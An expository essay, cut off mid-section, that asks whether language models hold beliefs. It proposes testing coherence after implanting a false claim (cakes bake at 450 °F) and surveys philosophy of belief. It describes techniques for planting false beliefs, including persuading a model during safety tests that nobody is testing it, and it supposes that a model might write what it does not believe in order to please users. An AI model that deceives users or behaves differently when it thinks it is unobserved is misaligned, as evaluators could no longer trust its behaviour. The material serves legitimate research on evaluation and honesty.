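# Do language models hold beliefs? Coherence after an intervention as a test

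## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In learning to predict text, a model also picks up much factual information, and researchers have found ways to change that information one fact at a time. They often say that the model used to believe one thing and now believes another. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the evidence ever justifies that description.

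In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a large set of generated documents that present 450 °F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, when the normal temperature is 350 °F. The model repeats the claim, but so would a person who had only memorised it for a quiz. A person who believed it would also act on it and draw conclusions from it, so Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about heat safety in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The maintenance question doesn't mention temperature. To get from 450 °F to a larger budget, the model has to reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so add to repair costs. In a transcript printed in the paper, it does reason from the higher figure.

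Suppose a model did this every time. Would that justify saying that it believes cakes bake at 450 °F?

People who test AI systems have practical reasons to want to know whether models hold beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, want a model to take a false statement for granted during a safety test, such as that nobody is testing it. A model that only played along would undermine the test. Lie detection also depends on the answer, because a lie is an assertion that the speaker does not believe, so a model that says something false because it has its facts wrong is only mistaken.

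### Inside a language model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model produces text. The program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write more than one token, the program picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

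The *weights* are the network's settings, billions of them in a modern model, and they ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects weights and activations to an older distinction in the philosophy of mind, between standing beliefs and current judgements. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although she isn't thinking about it. If a network has standing beliefs of that sort, they are in its weights, and a judgement it is making now would be in its activations.

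A model's weights come from training. During *pretraining*, the model receives the beginning of a passage, say from Wikipedia, and predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that followed a little more probable. *Post-training* turns this predictor into an assistant. In one common form, people rate alternative answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what an author wrote, whether or not it is true. Post-training puts at least some pressure on the model to answer truthfully and without contradicting itself, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, but nobody knows how much effect this pressure has.

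An *intervention* is a deliberate change made to see what else changes. Researchers can intervene in three places, of which the prompt is the easiest. They can state, in the text that the model reads before the user's question, that cakes bake at 450 °F. The effect ends with the conversation. A change to the weights lasts, and it is usually called an *edit* when it aims to alter what the model treats as true. Researchers can compute a small, targeted edit that replaces 350 with 450 in the model's answer about cake temperature, or they can train the model further. Further training on generated documents, as in the baking case, is called *synthetic document finetuning*.

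A change to the activations lasts for a single run and allows the finest control. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave a model the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" and asked what Anna thinks, and the model answered blue. When they copied in one thin slice of activations from a parallel run about a red cup, changing nothing else, the model answered red.

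### Probes and degrees of belief

Researchers can read activations as well as alter them. Their standard instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier, separate from the model, that receives the activations and never the text. From the activations alone it has to work out some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. One simple recipe takes a set of true statements and a set of false ones, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts:

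w = μ(true) − μ(false)

ŷ = σ(w · a)

Here μ(true) and μ(false) are the two averages, and a stands for the activations on a new statement. The difference w is a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so a high ŷ means the new statement resembles the true ones. Pushing the activations along w during a run is one form of *steering*. Probes can mislead, because the true sentences in the training set may share another property, such as being easy to check online, and the probe may have learned to detect that property instead.

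Belief in the everyday sense is all or nothing, but it has a numerical counterpart, *credence*, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. In Chalmers's example, someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. In the cake example, an intervention might raise the model's credence in 450 °F from near 0 to only 0.6. The repair estimate should then rise by less than it would if the model were fully convinced.

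A model's credence is awkward to measure because it could appear in either the probability the model gives an answer or the confidence it states in words. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues imagine a model completing a sentence about Beyoncé's latest album. The model can give the title "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it can be certain to write that title and then add that it is 80% sure. An intervention that changes the probability may leave the stated confidence unchanged, or vice versa.

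### The test as a procedure

An early version of the test comes from Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. Bring a model to accept "A viper is a vertebrate", and it should also accept "A viper has a brain". Its verdict on whether vipers are venomous should stay put, because that is a separate question about the same animal, and so should its verdict on whether Chile is a country. For the baking claim the whole procedure runs like this:

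1. Choose a claim p that the model at present rejects, and record how the model answers and acts now. This is the *implanted claim*: cakes bake at 450 °F.
2. Before touching the model, list the *downstream consequences*, meaning answers and actions that ought to change if the model accepts p but that do not simply restate it. The oven code and the repair budget belong here. List some *control claims* too, which ought to stay as they are, such as the boiling point of water.
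3. Intervene.
4. Measure everything on both lists again.
5. Compare the pattern with what someone who believed p, and otherwise had the model's information, would say and do.

What the test looks for is *coherence*, agreement among a system's answers and actions by the rules of logic and probability.

In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one implanted claim is that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. The post uses lists of twenty statements each. One list contains downstream consequences of the claim, such as that schools have updated their science curricula for 2025. If R is the implanted claim and B is a downstream consequence, then P(B) < P(B | R) < 1, so R makes B more likely but not certain. The author removed any downstream statement that merely repeated R. Another list contains the negations of the downstream statements,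 which should become less credible. The control statements include a remark about whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. For a control statement B, P(B | R) ≈ P(B), so R barely changes how likely B is.

The lists have to be written before anyone sees the model's answers, because almost any answer can look like a consequence of p to someone who has already seen it. Controls are needed because training could also change the oven code by making the model less accurate about kitchens in general. If the model now also gets the boiling point of water wrong, the new code is probably a result of that damage.

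Step 5 is difficult because what follows from a new claim depends on what else one believes, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues stress. For example, a bakery that starts baking at higher temperatures might buy sturdier ovens, and its repair bill could then stay flat. A surprising answer may therefore be a failure to update, or a sensible inference from a background belief that the tester does not know about.

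### Why change anything at all

A researcher could also check whether a model's answers agree with one another without intervening on the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which involved deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease. They gave each model 16 requests about every case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting such models, but leave open whether belief consists in this kind of usefulness.

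At least for well-documented facts, a model's answers could agree even if the model has no beliefs. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops, and then challenges, the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, passing on what people wrote without having beliefs of its own. If that view is right, a model's answers about cakes might agree because the people who wrote the cookbooks and oven manuals in its training text all knew the same thing. Nothing in the model would have to connect the answer about recipes to the answer about repairs.

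An intervention can count against that explanation. The old cookbooks and manuals still give 350 °F. If one change shifts the recipe, the oven code and the budget, but not the model's output about boiling water, the most likely reason is that all three depend on something the change altered.

The strength of this inference depends on the intervention. A surgical edit to a single sentence adds no text about budgets, so copying is unlikely to explain a changed budget. Thousands of generated documents might include such text. Slocum and colleagues generate theirs from a detailed description of a world where the false claim is true, and that description covers some of the claim's implications. A careful tester would therefore prefer consequences that the documents never mention. When the claim is in the prompt, the model can work directly from that sentence. Even if the changed answers share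 a cause, it may not be a belief, since a disposition to go along with a fiction could also change many answers at once.

### What a pass could show

The most modest conclusion is that the model *behaves as if p*. Sutradhar and Roger say this is all they mean by "believes". The evidence is that the model passes the test on a wide enough range of tasks. This conclusion is already useful, because it supports predictions about oven code that nobody has requested yet. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets people discuss such behaviour without first settling whether models have minds.

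Saying that the model has a *belief-like representation of p* adds the claim that an internal state registers p as true and that the model relies on this state to produce its answers. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, because training can teach a model to profess a belief. Sutradhar and Roger make this point and therefore examine activations as well. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for such a state. It should be accurate on topics the model is expected to know well, and coherent across negations and rephrasings. It should also be uniform, so that one method of reading it works across topics. Finally, the model must use it, which an intervention can test. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that uses them may start to recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

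To say that the model *believes p* is to make a stronger claim still. It requires an internal state that plays this role plus whatever else belief involves, and theories of belief disagree about what that is. Chalmers notes that people usually count beliefs as mental states. In that case only something with a mind can have them, and whether any AI system has a mind is controversial. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the room as being at 60 degrees, but it is much less plausible that it believes anything.

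Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs exactly when supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. On this view, good enough behaviour is enough to establish belief, without examining the system's internals. Anyone who rejects interpretationism needs further evidence or argument at each stage. For them, a pass on the cake test firmly supports only the claim about behaviour, though it also gives some evidence of a shared internal cause.

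### The model's beliefs and other people's

How well a model tracks what *other people* believe does not settle what the model itself believes about cakes. Steele and colleagues studied this ability with their cup example, in which the text states that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. A capable model answers blue about Anna's belief and red about the cup. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave two fairly small models stories about a character with a false belief. Probes recovered the character's belief and the true state of the story's world separately. But models may fail to acknowledge a user's mistaken belief, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

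In practice, it is hard to separate a model's own beliefs from those of a character it simulates. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues discuss the proposal that a model has no beliefs itself and only simulates the many writers of its pretraining text, each with beliefs of their own. An edit about cakes might then change only what the model attributes to one kind of speaker, such as recipe writers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the further difficulty that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A tester can at least vary the voice and the format. If the model uses 450 °F both when a user wants help with a birthday cake and when it writes oven code that involves no character, it is harder to attribute the figure to a recipe writer the model is imitating.

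## What theories of belief say about the test

Suppose the model that Slocum and colleagues trained uses 450 °F in its recipes, its oven code and its repair budget, and still gets the boiling point of water right. Whether it believes the baking claim then depends partly on the theory of belief. Some philosophers identify belief with a pattern in what a system does, others with a stored state that produces the pattern, and some add that a believer must answer to a standard of truth. An older distinction between beliefs and states that merely resemble them explains why a tester should check whether the model uses the claim in tasks like the repair budget.

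### Beliefs and the states beneath them

Human minds hold much information that nobody would call belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the word *subdoxastic* (roughly, "below belief") for states that help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs. For example, English speakers can tell at once that a new sentence is ungrammatical, often without knowing why. If their minds do this by consulting stored rules of English, a speaker believes that the sentence is ungrammatical but doesn't believe the rule, which she may never have heard of. Stich also cites an experiment in which the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive but couldn't say what was different about it. Their minds had registered the size of the pupils, but Stich doubts that they had a belief about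 it.

He finds two differences between beliefs and these other states. People can ordinarily report their beliefs and become conscious of them, but they can't do this with the rules of their grammar. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. For example, a linguist might believe some rule r, while an ordinary speaker's mind merely stores it. Both learn that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker won't, because her stored rule contributes only to understanding and judging sentences.

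The isolation also holds in the other direction. Someone can acquire a belief from a trusted friend, an instrument reading or an argument. But depth perception relies on states that register tiny differences between the images on the two retinas, and a person probably couldn't reach one of those states by inference from any belief.

This is the strongest philosophical reason to look at downstream consequences. A small edit to a model's answer about cakes might produce something like the speaker's stored rule. The model would then give 450 °F whenever a user wanted the baking temperature, but wouldn't use the number in other inferences. Stich's contrast concerns how widely a state is used in inference, so a remote consequence such as the repair budget is better evidence of belief than a near one such as the conversion to 232 °C, which shows little. A tester can also copy the Chomsky example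 and supply the connecting premise. For example, the tester could invent an insurer that no training document mentions, tell the model that it refuses to cover any bakery that runs its ovens above 400 °F, and then ask whether a cake bakery could get a policy.

A single successful inference would not satisfy Stich, because he rejects the philosopher Gilbert Harman's view that only beliefs take part in inference. Harman also thought that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, so he was prepared to count retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. If Stich is right, a model could draw a real inference from 450 °F without believing the figure, and whether it believes the figure depends on how many different inferences the figure can enter.

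Other philosophers have questioned whether integration marks the boundary of belief. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a principle of grammar holds but draws no conclusions from it. This person's state has one of Stich's two marks of belief, conscious access, but lacks the other, integration, so a theorist has to decide which one matters. The choice matters in practice for language models because testers can measure integration but have no agreed way to find out whether a model is conscious of anything. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people put into words are less sophisticated than they seem, that unspoken states are more sophisticated than they seem, and that both meet criteria such as integration imperfectly. Stich also grants that people miss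 many inferences and make invalid ones. The difference between beliefs and other states therefore looks like one of degree, and no particular number of consequences marks the point where belief begins.

Stich counts many more states as representations. For him, a state represents p if it resembles the belief that p in some interesting respect, such as its usual causes or some of the inferences it is used in. How much resemblance is enough depends on the purposes of the investigation. A model could therefore have a belief-like representation of the baking claim that is still far from being a belief.

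### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis judge whether a system has a belief by how well that belief would explain its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour is well predicted by attributing beliefs to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes, with no further fact hidden inside the speaker.

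On this account, passing a wide enough version of the test comes close to establishing that the model holds the belief. Dennett adds a condition that excludes thermometers: attributing beliefs has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Saying that the model repeats its training documents explains its cake recipes well, but is a poor explanation of a correct answer about the invented insurer. A failure is direct evidence against belief, although an interpreter can sometimes keep the attribution by changing another one, for example by supposing that the model also thinks bakeries buy sturdier ovens. If every wrong answer needs a separate adjustment like this, it is simpler to drop the claim that the model believes cakes should be baked at 450 °F.

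Interpretationists and many philosophers who define belief by dispositions to act attribute beliefs and desires together. According to Robert Stalnaker, someone who believes p is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. On this view, code that sets an oven to 450 °F is evidence that the model believes cakes should bake at that temperature only if the model is trying to bake a good cake, because a saboteur who knew the right temperature might write the same code.

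Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have goals of the required kind. As evidence for such goals, they describe coding agents, which are models that use tools to complete long programming tasks. These agents break a task into parts, run tests and change their plan when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe about the code and what they are trying to achieve. But users set the agents' goals, and an agent may start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's behaviour a great deal, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

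They consider two replies, which have different consequences for the test. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs. A tester should then require coherence within a conversation but not across conversations. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour, and the model may often write things it does not believe. Instability would then not be evidence against belief, but a tester could no longer infer beliefs from answers, and passing the test would be much weaker evidence of belief.

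The complaint about memory applies to some agents more than others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents are language models with a written record of what they have observed and planned. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident and asked what activities they would like, and its many conversations that day would be hard to explain without that goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for a belief in these agents is a sentence in the record. If so, one could intervene by rewriting a line of the record and then watch what the agent does.

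### Dispositions and in-between cases

Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of tendencies. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. A person with that belief tends to call them hideous if asked, refuse to wear them, think a little less of a friend who wears them, and feel revulsion when she sees them. Having the belief means having enough of these tendencies, just as being an extravert means having enough of the tendencies typical of extraverts. The brain produces the tendencies, but the belief consists in the tendencies themselves, so a creature with a quite different brain could share it.

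Schwitzgebel describes people who have only part of the pattern as in-between cases, and on his account there is no further fact about whether they really believe. A model that writes 450 °F into recipes and oven code but doesn't use it when planning budgets may likewise be an in-between case for the baking claim. A useful report on such a model would describe where the pattern holds.

The typical pattern also includes conscious experience, such as the feeling of surprise when a belief turns out to be false. No test of answers can establish that a model has conscious experience. If it has none, Schwitzgebel counts it at best as an in-between case, however well it performs. He therefore introduces a substitute, *belief\**, which doesn't require experience. A language model believes\* p if it would consistently output p when asked, often output p when p bears on another question, and rarely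 deny p or write as though it didn't know. It must also be disposed to combine p with its other beliefs\* to reach conclusions that matter to what it is writing, and all these dispositions must last unless it receives new evidence against p. Passing a broad intervention test is good evidence of belief\*, provided the tester also checks that the answers are stable.

Schwitzgebel tried the idea on two models in March 2025. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then counted along the row in the same reply and arrived at cobalt. He judged that the models of the time lacked beliefs\* about such matters but might well have them about Paris being the capital of France. AI has advanced so much since then that the example is now useful mainly to illustrate what the criterion excludes.

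Schwitzgebel expects the asterisk to disappear in ordinary speech. For example, a nursing robot might store a patient's pills in a drawer. If someone moves the pills while it is away, and it returns to the old drawer and asks whether anybody has taken them, people will say it thought they were there. He predicts that the meaning of "belief" will shift to cover such cases, and that people will then need other words for questions about consciousness.

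The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum consider the account unscientific because they think a science of belief should describe the mechanisms that produce the tendencies. Schwitzgebel replies that such a science would describe only humans, or perhaps mammals, and that a general account of belief should not rule out aliens or AI systems because they are built differently. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object to the role Schwitzgebel gives consciousness. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly know that it had beliefs while still being unsure whether it was conscious.

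Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, takes a position close to belief\* but keeps the ordinary concept of belief. He distinguishes deep concepts such as nausea, which are tied to particular bodily mechanisms, from shallow ones such as belief, which apply to a system more or less regardless of how it works inside. He proposes that models may have belief-like states to a limited degree, along several dimensions. This graded view fits the results of an intervention test better than a yes-or-no verdict, but it leaves open how much of each dimension is enough for a given purpose.

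### A machine that answers from a list

All these accounts rely mainly on behaviour, and a famous thought experiment suggests that behaviour is not enough. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. For consistency, they give one side of each conversation the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha. When a user types a sentence, a machine that stores the list finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the user replies, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

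The machine answers sensibly whatever the user types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance. He was arguing against the view that a capacity for sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. He thought older objections had already refuted purely behavioural definitions of belief. One of these was that a perfect actor could show all the right behaviour without having the mental state.

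Such a machine could never exist in practice. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might use a hundred such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. That reply is good enough against a definition, but it matters less to a tester, who wants to know what probably explains a real model's answers and can ignore explanations that no physical computer could run.

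Critics can also dispute what Block's example shows. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Someone who thinks only behaviour matters can also accept the odd result. Schwitzgebel points out that, on such views, even a solid balsa wood object would have beliefs if it always acted as a believer would.

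Real language models are not lookup tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models can memorise only a limited number of passages word for word, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic holds that models fill in the gaps between memorised examples and fail on cases too different from any of them. Some evidence supports this view, since slight changes to a familiar puzzle can make a model's performance collapse.

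Block's machine would pass the intervention test if the claim were in the prompt. Its programmers have already written sensible continuations for every conversation that opens with the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, including those that go on to oven code and repair budgets. A test that intervenes only on the prompt therefore cannot distinguish a system that has beliefs from one that looks up its replies in a list.

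If someone edits one stored line about cake temperature in the lookup table, only the conversations containing that line change. Its answers about the budget stay the same, because nothing in the table connects the two topics. If a small edit to a real model also changes its answers about the budget, the model is probably not a lookup table on this topic. Training on thousands of documents gives weaker evidence, because it resembles having the programmers rewrite much of the list.

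Even a clean result rules out only this one way of imitating a believer. Block describes another machine, which calculates the path of every particle in a particular person's body and uses the results to answer as that person would. He thinks it arguably isn't intelligent either, since it only computes trajectories. But altering the simulated brain in the right place would change many related answers together, so the machine would pass the test. The spread of a change across related answers is evidence of shared inner organisation, but a further argument is needed to show that this organisation is a believer's.

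### Belief as a stored state

For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, a system believes p when an internal state represents p and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein apply two of Fodor's conditions to language models. The state must affect what the system does, and those effects must resemble ordinary reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, describe a strict kind of inference. It works on representations built from parts, like sentences, and follows a logical rule that applies in the same way to any subject. A model that associates high temperatures with worn-out equipment might produce the larger repair budget without any such inference.

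On this account, either result of the test is indirect evidence. A pass suggests that a suitable state exists, but another mechanism might have produced the same answers. If the model fails, the state might still exist, with something preventing it from affecting the answers. A representationalist therefore wants to intervene on the activations as well.

The best-known example involves Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a probe might in principle have computed the board from the moves, the researchers also altered the activations to change a square. The model's predicted moves then changed to fit the altered board,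 which is the kind of orderly change the baking test checks for. Later work found that Othello-GPT relies at least partly on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict. Such a collection can thus produce orderly consequences, so a representationalist has to decide how much unity belief requires.

Causal influence alone is not enough for belief. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The model had clearly been using that information. But in a human speaker, the information that decides between "is" and "are" is a good example of what Stich called subdoxastic, meaning that it falls short of belief. A representationalist therefore also needs something like Stich's condition that the state can contribute to a wide range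 of conclusions.

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models have internal representations of the world. They expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that this access is less useful than it seems. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. As the philosopher Michael Bratman uses the term, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Someone planning a garden party may order a tent on the assumption that it will rain, although she thinks it probably won't. Acceptance influences action and has to be fairly coherent, so an internal state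 could meet many of the criteria for belief, including most of Herrmann and Levinstein's four, and still be an acceptance rather than a belief.

According to Friedman and Duede, belief responds to evidence and otherwise stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. They doubt that present probes can detect this difference, and they want researchers to first observe models across many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, tools, earlier text and training. They borrow the point from neuroscience, where critics have doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. To apply this to the baking claim, a tester can ask what oven temperature to use for a cupcake for a child's toy kitchen, and for a bakery's order of a thousand wedding cakes, where a mistake would be expensive. If the model uses 450 °F for the first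 and goes back to 350 °F for the second, it had only accepted the higher figure.

Friedman and Duede are right that a probe alone cannot draw this distinction. But behavioural evidence has the limits Block described, and Friedman and Duede agree that studying internal mechanisms can help. Millière and Buckner recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with interventions on the mechanism, which seems the better policy here. Varying the stakes can separate belief from acceptance, and changing the activations can show whether the same internal state influences behaviour in both the toy kitchen and the wedding order.

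### Beliefs that answer to a standard

On normative accounts, a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450 °F has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes philosophers who deny that belief has any norm, those who think it has one only as a matter of definition, and those who think the norm has real force. She argues that if either of the last two groups is right, language models cannot have beliefs, given their structure.

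Anyone who accepts her argument will learn nothing about belief from the test, because even perfect coherence would show only that the model's states behave like beliefs. The argument assumes that belief involves a norm, so a philosopher who denies this can set it aside. There is also some reason to think that a standard of correctness can apply to a model's states. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that starts from post-training on human ratings, which favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers. This may give those states the function of tracking facts, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood, and a state with that function can be wrong. The proposal doesn't settle whether a model has any obligation to be right or coherent.

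Grace Helton argues that a state that cannot respond to evidence is not a belief, because believers are obliged to revise their beliefs in the face of strong counter-evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that although a language model's weights stay fixed after training, the model does adjust to information within a conversation, so at least its passing judgements could qualify as beliefs, even if what is stored in the weights could not. A tester can apply Helton's idea to an implanted claim by giving the model a good reason to doubt it, such as a tray of cakes that burned at 450 °F in a working oven. If no evidence could change the model's answer, under Helton's principle that would be evidence that the model does not believe the claim, however deeply the training had fixed it.

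### Beliefs that work only in some contexts

People are often incoherent about things they plainly have beliefs about, which complicates treating a failure as evidence that belief is absent or partial. David Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. He had never noticed, because different parts of the set guided him on different occasions and he never used the whole set at once.

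Philosophers call a mind *fragmented* when it has separate bodies of belief. On Stalnaker's account, people can know two facts and miss what follows from them because each fact belongs to a different body of belief and they haven't yet combined the two. Andy Egan argued that fragmentation can be useful because perception sometimes gives people false beliefs, and an error in one part of a fragmented mind does less damage to the rest.

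A model's information about cakes might be fragmented. It could use the 450 °F figure in recipes, oven code and warnings about burns, but answer questions about accounts using older information in which ovens run cooler. On a strict reading of the test, this model fails. A defender of fragmentation can say that it believes the claim when dealing with cooking but not when dealing with accounts. Friedman and Duede mention this possibility as another reason to observe models in many contexts, since each context might bring out a different belief.

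The defence needs limits, or it would excuse every failure. If a tester may divide contexts as finely as she likes, every prompt can have its own fragment, unconnected to the others, which is a description of Block's list. The idea becomes testable once it predicts where failures fall. They should follow recognisable boundaries between subjects or tasks, and within a boundary the implanted claim should still combine freely with new information. For example, the model should be able to apply the claim to the invented insurer if the question comes up while it is discussing ovens. A reminder may also help, as it presumably would have helped Lewis. If a model has just budgeted for cool ovens and corrects the budget without further prompting after reading its own recipe, the first answer looks like a failure to combine two pieces of information. If it leaves the budget alone, there is much less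 reason to say that the number in the recipe was ever a belief about ovens.

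## What would count as a coherent change of belief

A tester who marks the budget wrong needs some idea of what the right budget would be. The tester can't look it up, because no real bakery trade is based on cakes that bake at 450 °F. Instead, the tester has to start from what the model accepted before the intervention and work out how that should change to fit the implanted claim. Philosophers and computer scientists have two main theories of how to do this, one for beliefs that a person simply has or lacks and one for credences.

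### Revising a set of beliefs

The standard theory of all-or-nothing belief is AGM, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), K is the set of sentences a person believes, including everything that follows logically from them. *Expansion*, written K + p, adds p and whatever then follows. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest. *Revision*, K ∗ p, combines them:

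K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

A model that accepts the baking claim first gives up the belief that cakes don't bake at 450 °F, along with anything that implies it, and then adds the claim. The result must contain p, and it must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. It may contain only what K and p together imply. The principle behind these rules is that a believer should give up as little as possible.

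The AGM rules often leave a choice about which belief to give up. Suppose the model also believes that cookbooks give 350 °F and that cookbooks get baking temperatures right. It can't keep both beliefs, but the rules allow it to give up either one. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the model should doubt the cookbooks before it doubts that heat wears out equipment.

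Two people can even start with the same beliefs, learn the same fact, and rationally end up with different beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes this about Ms Smith because he thinks she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it, while Abe's belief about her vote doesn't depend on the party's position. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Asking them beforehand about the party's plans or her vote would not have revealed this difference. Two models could likewise give the same answers about ovens and budgets before an intervention and different but equally coherent answers after it.

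AGM is too permissive for a tester in one respect. Its rules allow a believer who meets a contradiction to discard everything except the new sentence and its consequences, so a model that accepted 450 °F and forgot the boiling point of water would satisfy them. Later theorists added conditions that protect beliefs unconnected to the new one. The control claims in the intervention test likewise check that unconnected beliefs stay the same.

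AGM is too strict in another respect, because it requires the believer to accept every new sentence. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this among the criticisms of the theory, along with its lack of guidance about repeated changes. Makinson described a later alternative in which some core beliefs are immune and the believer rejects anything that conflicts with them. By that standard, a model can coherently reject a claim about 450 °F that it reads in its prompt. The intervention has then failed to give the model a new belief, so there are no consequences for it to draw.

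### Updating credences

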